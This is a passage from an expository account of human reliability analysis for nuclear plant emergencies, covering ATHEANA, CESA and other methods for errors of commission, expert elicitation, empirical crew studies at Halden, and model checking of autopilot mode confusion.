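| Double bind | Every available choice has a serious drawback |
| Shift of attention | The crew stays with the first problem, which may be minor, after a more important one has developed |

A second catalogue deals with individual readings. Its questions help analysts think through how a crew would interpret each one. A change may be too small to notice, or so large that the needle sits at the end of its scale and looks like a broken gauge. A reading may be abnormal for this accident but normal for a different one. A late reading may conflict with a diagnosis the crew has already made, and the crew may then dismiss it as instrument error. False readings are a particular concern when they combine with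 true ones to resemble something the crew expects, such as the effects of maintenance already under way. (A wrong diagnosis from an AI adviser could mislead a crew in the same way.)

The guide's fullest illustration of step 6 combines a physical deviation with a difference between crews. A steam valve sticks open and the reactor starts to cool too fast. Someone has to go to the roof of the turbine building and close a second valve by hand within 30 minutes. Under the guide words "in addition," the analysts consider snow or ice on the roof, which they expect about 25% of the time. They know that about 20% of the plant's crews wait for the relevant procedure step before they call the person who will go to the roof, which could use up 10 to 15 of the 30 minutes. The other crews tend to call early. The analysts combine the two conditions into one deviation scenario, which would apply to 0.25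 × 0.2, or 5%, of these accidents. The late call and the snow or ice together leave very little margin for closing the valve in time.

A team with guide words and a long catalogue can invent deviations almost without limit, and each one that survives screening needs its own probability estimate. Under the guide, analysts keep a scenario if conditions strongly favour an error, the crew is unlikely to recover, and the scenario is common enough to affect the total risk. They merge scenarios that are nearly alike. They must make these judgements early, on limited evidence, so they may discard a dangerous context as too improbable before it reaches the experts who could have corrected that impression.

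### Step 7: recovery in the feedwater example

The base case for the loss of feedwater assumes that the backup pumps fail immediately and completely. In a variation, they first run at reduced capacity. The steam generators are still receiving some water when the crew reaches the instruction to start feed and bleed, so the crew moves on without starting it. The pumps then fail completely. To save the core, the crew has to recognise the change and return to a step it has already passed.

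A second deviation makes the situation worse: the faults in the backup pumps look minor, and the crew expects to have them running again in a few minutes. Waiting therefore seems reasonable, as it did at Davis-Besse. The unsafe action is failing to start feed and bleed in time. This can happen even when every instrument is correct and nobody is careless.

In step 7, the analysts identify what action would allow recovery and assess whether the crew would have the time, cues, people and tools to take it. Here the crew could still start feed and bleed late, and low water in the steam generators would be the obvious cue. But the expectation that caused the delay would also slow the recovery, so an analyst who treated recovery on that cue as independent of the original error would overestimate its likelihood.

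If recovery seems very likely, the analysts can usually drop the deviation scenario. They keep the scenario if it is about as common as the base case, because even a small chance of failure could then matter. They always carry the base case forward.

### Steps 8 and 9: the numbers

The probability that a crew fails in a given accident scenario is a sum over all the contexts in which the accident might occur and all the unsafe actions that might cause the failure:

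P(*F* | *S*) = Σᵢ Σⱼ P(*C*ᵢ | *S*) × P(*U*ⱼ | *C*ᵢ, *S*)

Here *S* is the accident scenario, *F* is the failure, *C*ᵢ is one of the contexts and *U*ⱼ is one of the unsafe actions. Each term multiplies the probability of a context by the probability of the unsafe action in that context. The user's guide illustrates the formula with feed and bleed, using invented numbers.

| Context | Share of accidents | Crew fails to start | Crew stops too early | Contribution to failure |
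|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00909 |
| Deviation scenario | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01100 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 0.02009 |

The crew fails about 2% of the time. The deviation scenario accounts for a tenth of the accidents but more than half of the failures. A crew cannot stop something it never started, so the two unsafe actions cannot both occur and their probabilities can be added.

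The gap is much wider in another of the guide's illustrations, where a plant loses main feedwater once in ten years and the backup pumps fail once in 10,000 attempts, so the accident occurs once in 100,000 years. If the crew has a 0.5% chance of failing in the base case, the accident and a crew failure occur together 5 times in 100 million years. But if distracting alarms accompany half of these accidents, a quarter of the crews are unusually methodical, and a methodical crew facing such alarms fails 30% of the time, that context alone leads to 37.5 failures in 100 million years, seven and a half times the base-case figure. It covers one accident in eight and would produce about 90% of all the crew failures.

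These figures show what a base-case analysis could miss, but they are not evidence that real plants look like this. The developers acknowledge that the benefit depends on finding contexts that are both fairly common and very likely to produce errors. Dougherty disagreed with Bley and colleagues on this same point.

Analysts can often estimate the probability of a context from plant records and equipment failure rates, which show how often a gauge is out of service or extra alarms sound. Hardly any comparable data exist for the probability of the unsafe action, so a panel of experts estimates it in step 8. The guide recommends three to six people in one room, including operators if possible. Trainers are especially valuable because they have watched many crews handle many situations. A facilitator, usually a risk or reliability analyst, runs the session.

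The wording of the questions affects the answers. An operator asked "What is the chance that you might fail to start a needed pump?" will explain why that could never happen. The same operator may answer quite differently if the facilitator describes the alarms and readings and then asks, "What will you do now?" For similar reasons, the facilitator asks the experts for evidence, such as simulator sessions they have watched or past events at the plant, before asking for a probability. Once the group has settled on a list of evidence, each expert must say how hard the action would be and why, and may not simply agree with a colleague.

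To turn these descriptions into numbers, the experts imagine many crews facing the same situation. "Likely" means that about 5 crews in 10 would fail, "infrequently" means 1 in 10, "unlikely" means 1 in 100, and "extremely unlikely" means 1 in 1,000. The experts may choose values in between. Each expert first estimates the highest believable probability, then the lowest, then the most likely. Starting with the extremes reduces anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one thinks of. The experts then compare their reasons, may revise their estimates, and agree on a range for the group, which should be wide if they still disagree.

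The developers acknowledge that experts' probability estimates can be badly wrong. They cite research in which people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time but missed it in half the cases. They also cite experienced weather forecasters, whose probabilities match events very well. But a forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, while an expert on reactor emergencies may never learn how accurate an estimate was. The facilitator can help the panel reason more carefully but cannot provide that feedback.

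In step 9, the analysts enter the result in the plant's risk assessment, either as one combined probability for the failure or as a separate branch for each context and unsafe action. The guide favours separate branches for errors of commission, because a combined probability would hide them and because their effects later in the accident may differ.

### The 1998 peer review and the 1999 advisory letter

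Much of this apparatus is a response to criticism. In June 1998, four specialists, among them the psychologist Erik Hollnagel, spent two days in Seattle reviewing the draft. *Discussion of Comments from a Peer Review*, by Forester, Ramey-Smith and colleagues, reproduces their main comments and the developers' replies. The reviewers thought the method a significant improvement on earlier ones, and one of them knew of no other published approach that dealt so extensively with errors of commission. But they found the draft cumbersome, presumably very costly and too dependent on experts, and they warned that two teams might get quite different results. They also found no clear way to include the influence of management and organisation.

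The draft's most awkward gap was in the search itself. Analysts had to find situations that would mislead a crew, but at critical points the draft did not explain how. Forester and colleagues list too many places where "and then a miracle has to occur" among the limitations that emerged from the review and the 1997 trial. In 2000 the developers responded with the four searches and the catalogues of misleading features, which give a team a starting point and a way to check whether it has overlooked a type of problem. The team still has to imagine how the pieces would fit together at a particular plant, and no list of guide words fully removes that difficulty. One of the 1998 reviewers had warned that some of the most important unsafe actions might come from subtle interactions that even the right team, with plenty of time, would find very difficult to think of.

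The complaint about cost was harder to settle. Few organisations could assemble such a team without a clear benefit, and one reviewer doubted that a power company would make the effort for qualitative findings alone. The developers replied that the analysis would always need significant resources, and that they could not yet tell whether it would reveal large increases in calculated risk. In 2000 they said that better guidance had reduced the burden, but they gave no figures for time or money. Another reviewer suggested that a more streamlined search, without the probabilities, might still be useful for finding training scenarios and redesigning procedures.

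The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote to the NRC in December 1999 about the revised method (*NUREG-1624, Revision 1*, 1999). The committee approved of the shift from blaming operators to studying their circumstances, and it thought the qualitative part was achieving its purpose. It was not convinced by an application of the method to a fire, which had failed to identify the error-forcing contexts explicitly and did not seem better than simpler methods.

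The committee also objected to the term "error-forcing context," which it found inconsistent and sometimes misleading. The revised report defined the term as a situation in which human error is likely, but a later chapter said such a context might be too weak to raise the chance of error at all. The committee asked for a new, more descriptive term, but the NRC kept the old one. The 2007 definition is slightly softer, since unsafe actions now need only be "more likely," and the text distinguishes error-forcing contexts from the base case. But the guide's version of the formula uses the abbreviation for "error-forcing context" for every context, including the base case, so the notation is still inconsistent. A reader who takes "forcing" literally will also expect nearly every crew to fail, whereas in the guide's own example of a troublesome deviation, 90% of crews start feed and bleed.

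The committee had more success with its request for a screening process to keep analysts from spending months on actions that hardly mattered. Under the 2007 guide, analysts can skip the full search if the estimated chance of failure is already above about 30%, because finding more bad contexts would add little. They should concentrate on actions for which a higher error rate would noticeably change the plant's overall risk. This assumes that a rough assessment already includes the action, so the screening cannot cover an error of commission that nobody has thought of.

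The 2007 guide met only some of the other requests. The 1998 reviewers had asked for more attention to how crews work together, and the guide covers this at length, mainly because the thermal shock studies had shown how much crews differ. The advisory committee wanted explicit treatment of safety culture, particularly where operators must weigh safety against cost, but safety culture is not one of the 16 factors. The committee also wanted the method to cover routine work that can set off an accident, such as the mistaken draining of reactor coolant at the Wolf Creek plant in 1994, but the guide still leaves that out.

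Both groups had criticised the numbers. The version they saw borrowed from HEART, an older method with generic failure rates for different types of task, and the committee saw no effort to adapt HEART to its new use. The expert panels replaced HEART. They can consider a whole situation at once, whereas HEART adjusts for each factor separately, but the estimates still depend on expert judgement, which troubled the reviewers in 1998. In the final check in step 8, the panel compares its estimates with one another to see whether harder actions have higher failure probabilities, so it could pass even if every estimate were ten times too low.

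## Searching from the action backwards, and testing the predictions, 1995 to 2020s

An ATHEANA team starts from an accident and asks what the crew might do wrong in it. In the late 1990s the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research centre, developed Commission Errors Search and Assessment (CESA), which works in the opposite direction. CESA analysts list the actions that a plant's emergency procedures call for, then look for accidents in which one of those actions would seem right but do harm. Stopping the emergency water pumps, for example, is a normal part of recovering from many accidents, but it was the wrong thing to do at Three Mile Island.

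### Five methods applied to Davis-Besse

The institute also worked with GRS, a German reactor safety organisation, to compare five other methods. They applied each to loss-of-feedwater scenarios based on the 1985 Davis-Besse event, in which an operator pressed the wrong buttons and a supervisor put off feed and bleed. The five methods were ATHEANA; a screening procedure from the Borssele plant in the Netherlands; CREAM, by Erik Hollnagel, who had also reviewed the ATHEANA draft; CODA, which centres on the safety actions in procedures and training; and CAHR, which estimates an error's probability from how often similar errors appear in a database of past events.

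The researchers concluded that the central problem was finding the important errors among the many possible ones. All five methods narrowed the search by combining at least three of four elements: the task, the action, the failed system and the accident scenario. They suggested merging two kinds of search. ATHEANA and Borssele analysts start from equipment failures and ask whether a person could cause them, while CODA analysts start from what crews are trained to do. CESA combines the two in a similar way.

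The researchers thought that engineers could estimate how often a strongly misleading situation arises, but they considered estimating the chance of an error in milder situations an unsolved problem. Their comparison could not show which method would have predicted the Davis-Besse errors, because everyone involved already knew what the crew had done.

### How CESA narrows the search

After listing the actions, CESA analysts work out which equipment each action would disable and how much that equipment matters. They measure its importance by "risk achievement worth," the factor by which the plant's calculated risk would rise if the equipment were certain to fail:

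Risk achievement worth = (core damage frequency with the equipment failed) ÷ (normal core damage frequency)

A value of 1 means that losing the equipment makes no difference, and a value of 100 means that core damage becomes 100 times as frequent. Analysts set a threshold, such as 10, and drop actions that affect only equipment below it. They then go through the most frequent accident sequences in the plant's risk assessment to find those in which a harmful action could occur, and read the procedures to see what would lead a crew to take it. Finally, they describe each remaining scenario in detail and estimate its probability.

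Tukhbyet-olla, Kang and Kim (2015), in *Identification of Error of Commissions in the LOCA Using the CESA Method*, applied all but the last step to the APR1400, a Korean reactor design. They considered only accidents in which cooling water leaks out of the reactor.

| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| Actions in the emergency procedure for a leak | 54 |
| Equipment failures with a risk achievement worth above 15 | 152, in 12 systems |
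| Actions that could cause one of those failures | 3 |
| Actions with a plausible scenario among the top 100 accident sequences | 1 |

The three actions were stopping safety injection (the emergency water pumps), closing off a tank of emergency water, and stopping the sprays in the reactor building. Safety injection had by far the highest risk achievement worth, about 449, and stopping it was the only one of the three actions that remained in the search. The procedure allows the crew to stop the pumps when the reactor's water is more than 15°C below boiling, the pressurizer is more than 30% full and its level is steady or rising, at least one steam generator can remove heat, and the water level in the reactor vessel is above 15%. After a small leak, all these conditions might hold while the reactor still needed the pumps. The Three Mile Island crew had relied mainly on the pressurizer level.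 The newer procedure adds several checks, but the search still led to stopping safety injection.

The result depends heavily on the thresholds. The emergency water tank had a risk achievement worth of 19.3, so a second-stage threshold of 20 would have excluded it. Ranking accident sequences by frequency can also be misleading, because the frequencies come from a model that does not yet include the crew switching equipment off by mistake. A sequence in which the pumps fail can rank low because the pumps are reliable, even if a confused crew would be quite likely to stop them.

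### The Swiss pilot study

Reer, Dang and Hirschberg (2004), in *The CESA method and its application in a plant-specific pilot study*, tried the full method at a Swiss nuclear plant. They found that it could identify plausible situations for errors of commission and made preliminary probability estimates for four of them. Reer (2008), in *Review of advances in human reliability analysis of errors of commission*, lists the results in a table, where each probability is the chance of the error once the accident has begun.

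| Wrong action | Accident | Probability | What makes the error more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping safety injection | Leak of reactor coolant | 0.000064 (1 in 16,000) | Stress |
| Cutting back or stopping feedwater | Partial loss of the cooling for equipment on the steam side | 0.00062 (1 in 1,600) | Backup feedwater fails late, so the readings mislead; the crew may also respond out of habit |
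| Closing off cooling water to the reactor coolant pumps | Loss of AC power | 0.0011 (1 in 900) | Stress |
| Starting a reactor coolant pump | Partial loss of the cooling for equipment on the reactor side | 0.012 (1 in 80) | The procedure can mislead, and the crew wants to prevent a steam bubble |

The last error, which could contribute to a leak through the pump's seals, is nearly 200 times as likely as the first and is the only one of the four in which the crew starts something. According to Reer, most errors in studies of this kind involve stopping equipment or preventing it from starting. An analyst who looked only for those would have missed the most probable error in the pilot study.

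The estimates are less solid than the scenarios. They come from THERP, a 1983 handbook of human error rates, and the rate for stopping safety injection relies on figures for misreading displays. Reer, who led the development of CESA, doubts that such figures apply to an operator who reads the display correctly but makes the wrong decision. Podofillini and Dang, who later worked on an alternative called CESA-Q, describe situations by the factors that led operators to make inappropriate decisions in real events.

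In a later study, *A pilot study for errors of commission for a boiling water reactor*, Podofillini, Dang and colleagues (2013) interviewed staff at a Swiss plant and estimated the error probabilities with ATHEANA's expert-panel approach. They found that the most important errors of commission contributed about as much to the plant's risk as the most important errors of omission. If other plants are similar, a risk assessment without errors of commission omits a large part of the human contribution to risk. The evidence is still narrow, since the CESA pilot studies all took place in Switzerland and were run by the method's own developers.

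### ATHEANA and CESA on stopping safety injection

The ATHEANA report of 2000 contains its own analysis of a crew that stops safety injection during a small leak. The analysts divided the accident by where the water was escaping. For a broken pipe or vessel, they estimated a 1-in-10 chance that the break was in the pressurizer or the pipe leading to it, and a 1-in-10 chance that a crew facing such a break would stop the pumps, for a combined probability of 0.01. If a safety valve on the pressurizer had stuck open, they considered the situation misleading in every case, so the probability of the crew stopping the pumps was 0.1. They also considered a relief valve that had broken internally and gave a false "closed" signal, but this was so rare that it added little.

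The ATHEANA estimate for a broken pipe or vessel is about 150 times the Swiss one. Part of the gap must come from differences between the plants, and the Swiss analysts also allowed for the crew noticing and correcting the error, which the ATHEANA analysts did not. But the ATHEANA analysts gave separate weight to misleading leaks at the top of the system, like the one at Three Mile Island, while the Swiss estimate rests mainly on standard conditions. A CESA team can find these leaks when it studies the scenario in detail, but the method's initial screening does not require the team to look for them.

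For cutting back feedwater, by contrast, the CESA team's estimate was about 12,000 times as high as ATHEANA's. The ATHEANA analysts considered a crew that is worried about overcooling the reactor (a chance of 1 in 10) while several steam generator level gauges fail within half an hour (1 in a million). They estimated that half of all crews would then cut the flow, which gives a probability of 5 in 100 million. Reer finds this hard to defend, because it implies that the error is negligible in 99.99999% of feedwater losses. Operators at Davis-Besse and at the Trojan plant in Oregon had reduced the cooling from the steam generators while the level gauges were available. The CESA team's scenario required only that the backup pumps fail later than the crew expected, with no gauge failure.

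An ATHEANA team can learn a great deal about one accident and still overlook an ordinary way for the error to happen. The work is also slow, and the search for misleading contexts for these two actions takes up dozens of pages. Reer warns that analysts short of time may take shortcuts, such as considering only failed instruments. CESA covers more of the plant for the same effort, but it can miss familiar actions that no procedure mentions. It can also miss errors that defeat safety functions the crew has to start by hand. ATHEANA's list of informal rules, such as stopping a pump that has lost its oil pressure, covers some of the familiar actions.

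### What MERMOS, the GRS method and MDTA add

In MERMOS, a method developed by the French power company EDF, analysts write short stories about how a crew could fail at a task. In one story, a relief valve sticks open and the crew must keep safety injection running for an hour. The crew believes the reactor has enough water. Pressure in the reactor building rises sharply, and the crew switches off the pumps to reduce the flow through the leak and limit any release of radioactivity. The supervisor goes along with this, and the safety engineer is absent or agrees. The crew knows there is a leak and makes the error because it is pursuing a different goal.

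Analysts give each element of a story a probability between 0.01 and 1 and multiply them. They add up the results for all the stories and include an allowance, *r*, for failures that nobody has imagined:

P(failure) ≈ *r* + Σⱼ Πᵢ *p*ⱼᵢ

Here *p*ⱼᵢ is the probability of element *i* in story *j*, and *r* is between 0.00003 and 0.0003. The allowance is a matter of judgement, but it accounts for stories missing from the list, which ATHEANA's formula does not. Multiplying the probabilities can magnify small differences of opinion. If an analyst gave each of the seven elements in the story above a probability of 0.3, the result would be about 0.0002, while a colleague who chose 0.4 would get about 0.0016, more than seven times as much.

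The GRS method adds a checklist of 24 tendencies in human thinking, such as overestimating the chance that an action will work or neglecting a reading that has not changed for a long time. The analyst uses the checklist and the ergonomics of the task to place a situation on a five-point scale with error probabilities of 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The analyst therefore does not have to invent a probability, but Reer notes that the method has no explicit rule for choosing a level and that some of the tendencies could apply to many emergencies.

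Analysts using Misdiagnosis Tree Analysis (MDTA), a method from South Korea, follow the decision points in a plant's diagnostic procedure and calculate how often each one would lead the crew to take the wrong branch. The cause may be the plant's behavior, a faulty instrument or an operator's mistake. In the published example, a crew mistakes a small leak for a broken steam pipe. In about two-thirds of small leaks, the reactor's water stays far enough below boiling that one of the usual signs of a leak is missing. The pressure in the steam generators falls (probability 1), as it would with a broken steam pipe. The crew must also misread a rule about the pressure in the reactor building, which has a probability of 0.006. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.667 × 1 × 0.006 = 0.004, and a second route to the same misdiagnosis brings the total to 0.00644.

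The analysts assume that a crew with this diagnosis will certainly stop safety injection. The crew can still recover, but the procedure fails to lead it back to the right action 20% of the time, and a technical adviser who separately checks the plant's safety functions misses the problem 10% of the time. The chance of an uncorrected error is therefore 0.00644 × 0.2 × 0.1, or about 0.00013, which is twice the Swiss estimate for stopping safety injection.

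The physical part of the calculation is MDTA's main contribution, because engineers can simulate leaks of different sizes and see which ones look like something else. The human part is still largely guesswork. Leaving out the figures for operators misreading information or rules would cut the probability of this misdiagnosis by 96%. Those figures come from expert judgement and a method that appears to draw on THERP.

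Reer concluded in 2008 that, after more than ten years of research, analysts still had no set of methods that would work within the limits of an industrial risk assessment and stand up to a regulator's review. He recommended applying the existing methods on a large scale rather than inventing new ones.

### Forecasts against real crews

An international group at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway tested whether analysts can predict what a crew will do, which none of these estimates shows. The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) sums up the results. Fourteen licensed crews each handled four accidents in a full-scale simulator: easy and hard versions of a burst steam generator tube and of a loss of feedwater. Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of forecasts, covering 15 ways a crew could fail.

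The organisers kept the test blind. The crews did not know which accidents were coming, the Halden staff analysed the crews' performance without seeing the forecasts, and the assessors evaluated the forecasts before they saw any results.

When a steam generator tube bursts, the crew has to identify and isolate the damaged generator. All 14 crews did so in the easy version of this scenario. In the hard version, the radiation readings on the steam side had failed, and seven of the 14 did not succeed. Because the task was the same, this is good evidence for ATHEANA's premise that the circumstances can matter more than the crew's general competence.

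Fourteen crews are enough to show that a forecast of 1% is wrong if seven of them fail. If none fail, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 19%, at the 95% confidence level, so the easy scenarios could not distinguish a forecast of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000. Most of the estimates in the Swiss pilot study are in or below that range.

The numerical forecasts did poorly even on the hard tasks. Different methods gave very different probabilities for the same failure, and *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a later review, describes a spread of nearly three orders of magnitude between the calculated and experimental results. Several forecasts for the hardest tasks were too low. Some analysts had not considered that the crew might misunderstand the situation. Others correctly identified what would cause trouble but did not reflect it in the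 probability. Many sets of forecasts also ranked the tasks' difficulty wrongly, particularly for the burst tube. No method was consistently cautious or optimistic, so a regulator cannot assume that a particular method gives a safe upper limit.

The written forecasts were more accurate. Analysts who asked how a crew might fail and what circumstances would lead to it, as ATHEANA and MERMOS both require, often described what the crews went on to do. *Errors of Commission in HRA* (He, Andersson and colleagues, 2018) notes that the ATHEANA team's account matched the crews' behaviour well for most of the harder tasks. Switzerland's nuclear regulator, ENSI, reported that CESA predicted the factors that influenced the operators well, but ENSI had a stake in the method because one of the two analysts who applied it worked there. Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better probabilities, though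 a correct description may be enough for someone who wants to fix a procedure or design a test.

The hard version of the feedwater accident shows what such a description has to capture. Two of the three steam generator level readings were wrong, which hid the signal to start feed and bleed. The displays showed the true trend, but the crews were absorbed in the procedure for restoring feedwater and did not stop to think about it. As a result, some crews let the generators boil dry, though those crews all started feed and bleed before the core would have been damaged.

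Most of the analysts had been too pessimistic about that recovery. They had assumed, as is common practice, that a crew that fails once is more likely to fail again. ATHEANA's warning about recovery in the feedwater example rests on the same reasoning. The NRC suggests weighing this assumption against new information and changes in the plant, which may help the crew see its mistake. A fixed penalty for an earlier failure looks wrong, though similar results from six scenarios would be stronger evidence.

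The study tested only part of what a scenario search has to do. The organisers chose the accidents and defined the failures, so the analysts did not have to find dangerous situations themselves. Most of the failures were omissions, such as not isolating a generator or not starting feed and bleed in time. The results support the claim that analysts can explain why a given situation will mislead a crew, but they give little evidence of how many such situations a CESA or ATHEANA team would overlook.

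### Analysts who use the same method

The Halden study could not establish how closely two teams using the same method would agree, because nearly every method had only one team. A follow-up at an American plant's simulator assigned several teams to each method, so the effect of the method could be separated from the effect of the analysts. Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, found that analysts applied parts of the same method differently, and that this could change their results. The other findings largely agreed with those from Halden.

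This bears out the 1998 warning by ATHEANA's reviewers that two teams might reach quite different conclusions. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* attributes the differences to unclear guidance, which makes the depth of an analysis depend largely on the analyst's knowledge and experience. The NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, responded by developing a combined method called IDHEAS, partly to make results more consistent. Disagreement is less of a problem for a plant that wants a list of dangerous situations than for one that needs a single probability. Two teams can combine different lists, but averaging two probabilities that differ by a factor of 100 doesn't show which team was right.

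### Why many risk assessments still leave these errors out

The NRC's 2005 guidance, NUREG-1792, recommends that future risk assessments address errors of commission. It says that analysts who do not go that far should at least search for conditions that make such errors more likely and ensure that those conditions do not exist. These are only recommendations, and He and colleagues found no specific requirement in the main American standard for risk assessments or in the Swedish and Finnish rules.

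Some regulators ask for more. British inspectors expect a plant to analyse systematically where operators might misdiagnose a situation, and to include credible misdiagnoses in its risk model. In Switzerland, a plant must state whether it has identified any errors of commission and, if so, discuss their consequences and possible countermeasures. A plant could apparently comply by stating that it had found none, even if it had not searched thoroughly.

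In 2017, He and colleagues surveyed nuclear organisations on behalf of a group of Nordic plants and the Swedish regulator. They received 18 replies from Europe, Asia, Africa and North America, 17 of which answered the question about errors of commission made after an accident has begun.

| Treatment in the risk assessment | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Includes the errors and their effects on the plant | 4 |
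| Includes them in error probabilities, but perhaps not their effects | 7 |
| Does not consider them | 6 |

The middle group may be missing the most important part. An older method such as THERP includes the chance that an operator turns the wrong switch, and an analyst can add this to the probability that the task fails. The model then accounts for the right pump not starting, but may not account for the operator shutting down a different one.

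This is a small survey, and the respondents included consultants, regulators and research institutes as well as power companies, so the proportions do not describe the world's reactors. The organisations were not complacent, though. Twelve of the 18 thought their treatment of these errors should or could be improved, but only four of the twelve planned to do so. When asked how important errors of commission were, seven called them important, four gave them low importance, and six did not know or had no information. (Three of the seven meant errors that start an accident, which risk assessments usually include already.)

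Errors of commission can be harder to model than omissions. An omission leaves equipment as it was, so the model needs only a branch in which the action does not happen. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Errors of Commission in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2000), the most significant errors of commission also disable other equipment needed to control the accident. Analysts may therefore have to rebuild the model's logic, as well as find the errors and estimate their probabilities.

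Plants are also reluctant to spend money on a problem of unknown size, and the size remains unknown because few plants have measured it. Podofillini and colleagues' result for the Swiss boiling water reactor is one of the few direct measurements, and it suggests that the problem is large enough to justify the effort.

A narrower search may be enough to meet the NRC's minimum. EDF Energy, which runs Britain's nuclear plants, tried a method that looks for complex errors of commission only at points where an operator has to make a decision. Analysts mark those points in the task descriptions they already prepare and ask what would happen if the operator chose wrongly. He et al. report that the method found such errors in a trial on a new safety case without needing many extra resources. It depends on the task description containing the right decisions, so it would be weak at finding actions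 that nobody expected the operator to consider.

Digital control rooms are likely to change which errors matter. He and colleagues recommend collecting new data on the types and rates of error in digital plants, since the older figures come from rooms full of switches and dials. Mosneron-Dupin and colleagues (1997), in *Human centered modeling in human reliability analysis*, had expected automation to turn operators into supervisors. They argued that "errors of intention," in which an operator deliberately takes a wrong action believing it is correct, would then become more important, and that risk studies hardly dealt with them.

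## System models and searches run by computer, 1997 to 2026

ATHEANA and CESA teams can examine only the scenarios they think of. In the late 1990s, researchers began to describe a machine and its operator in one model and search it systematically, usually by computer. A computer can try far more combinations than a team could discuss, although the operator in the model is much simpler than a real one.

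### Comparing an autopilot with the pilot's picture of it

In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew received clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude on the control panel, which armed the autopilot's "capture" function so that the climb would stop there. Near 5,000 feet, the autopilot began to level off and, as designed, disarmed capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This cancelled the levelling-off, and with capture disarmed, nothing limited the climb. "Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said as the aircraft passed 5,000 feet. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

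The captain apparently believed that one autopilot control set how the aircraft climbed and another set whether it stopped climbing. That belief was reasonable and was wrong only during the last part of a climb. The only warning was that the letters "ALT" disappeared from a small display window.

In 1997 the engineer Nancy Leveson and colleagues published a method for checking descriptions of automated systems by hand against a list of design features that tend to confuse operators. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, did the checking by computer, using model checking, an exhaustive search of everything a simplified system can do. Rushby described the autopilot and the pilot's understanding of it as two state machines, each a set of possible states with rules for moving between them. The autopilot's state consisted of its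 climb mode (one of four) and whether capture was armed. The pilot's understanding was reduced to whether the pilot expected the aircraft to stop at the chosen altitude. Six events could change these states: four pilot actions, the aircraft nearing the altitude, and the aircraft reaching it.

The two descriptions agree if this statement is always true:

pilot expects the aircraft to stop = (capture is armed) or (autopilot is levelling off)

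The program applied the events in different orders and reached a state that broke the rule in 0.24 seconds. It printed the path from the simulator: the pilot arms capture, the aircraft gets near the altitude, and the pilot selects a rate of climb.

Rushby already knew about that problem, so finding it again is weak evidence for the method. The later results are stronger evidence. Leveson and Palmer had analysed the same case by hand and proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its target altitude. Rushby made that change, ran the search again, and kept repairing the design until no mismatch was left.

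| Version of the autopilot | Path to a mismatch | What the pilot gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Arm capture, get near the altitude, select a rate of climb | Expects the aircraft to stop, but it will not |
| Capture stays armed until the aircraft levels off | Arm capture, press "altitude hold" | Thinks capture is still armed, but "hold" has disarmed it |
| "Hold" no longer disarms capture | Arm capture, get near the altitude, press the capture button again | Thinks capture is off, but the aircraft is still levelling off |
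| Capture button does nothing during levelling-off | None | |

Leveson and Palmer had not reported the second mismatch, though they had warned that their repair might conflict with other design goals. The final version has only seven reachable states, few enough to check on paper. By then, engineers routinely used such programs on hardware designs with tens of millions of states.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could reverse the pilot's belief at any moment. The design that had just passed then failed in many ways. He next added a light that was on whenever capture was armed and had the pilot look at it before every action, after which none of the pilot's actions led to a surprise. The light in this model is always right, but an analyst could just as easily model one like the valve light at Three Mile Island, which showed only the signal sent to the valve.

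Rushby did not know whether his description matched the real MD-88 autopilot, so the second and third mismatches may never have existed in an aircraft. His rules also allowed impossible sequences, such as reaching an altitude before getting near it. This was deliberate, because if a loose model passes the search, a stricter one will too, but a loose model can produce false alarms. In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (2013), Gelman, Feigh and Rushby paired the search with a simulation, which can help show whether a suspicious path could occur in flight.

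### Generating errors from a description of the task

Except in the forgetful version, Rushby's modeled pilot makes none of the slips that real operators make, such as skipping steps, repeating them or losing their place. Analysts can add such mistakes to a model by hand, but then they find only the consequences of mistakes they expected.

Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2012), in *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking*, used software to add operator errors to a model of a task. The analyst first models the correct way to do the task as a hierarchy of activities that break down into single actions. The software then lets the simulated operator omit an action, repeat it, jump to another part of the task or do something unplanned. These categories come from Erik Hollnagel, the developer of CREAM. A model checker searches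 the combined model of operator, machine and surroundings for any path that breaks a safety rule. When applied to a radiation therapy machine, the method found a potential problem caused by one of the generated errors, and a design change prevented it.

The analyst has to cap the number of errors, because the combinations multiply. If a task has 20 actions and each can go wrong in four ways, there are 80 ways to make one error, 3,040 ways to make two and 72,960 ways to make three. A low cap keeps the search manageable but makes it miss accidents that involve more errors than the cap allows.

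Bolton and Bass reduced the problem in *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models* by generating errors in whole activities. Each activity has conditions that determine when it should start, repeat and end. An operator who is not paying attention to those conditions may skip the activity, end it too soon, repeat it needlessly or start it at the wrong time. One lapse can therefore account for a group of wrong actions that the older method would have counted as several errors. Bolton and Bass tried this on the programming of a pump that lets patients give themselves pain relief. They found a problem caused by a generated error and used the same model to compare possible solutions.

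They use "commission" to mean starting an activity at the wrong time, which adds a third meaning to the two already in use. A commission in this sense doesn't involve wrong advice and need not involve harm. A later method by Bolton, Molinaro and Houser generates errors from a task-based classification.

All these errors are failures to carry out a correct plan. A nurse who gives fluids because an alert and a protocol call for them has carried out the plan. To find that case, the analyst would have to include the alert in the model, allow it to be wrong, and state a safety rule about patients with failing kidneys.

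### STPA: tracing an unsafe action to a mistaken belief

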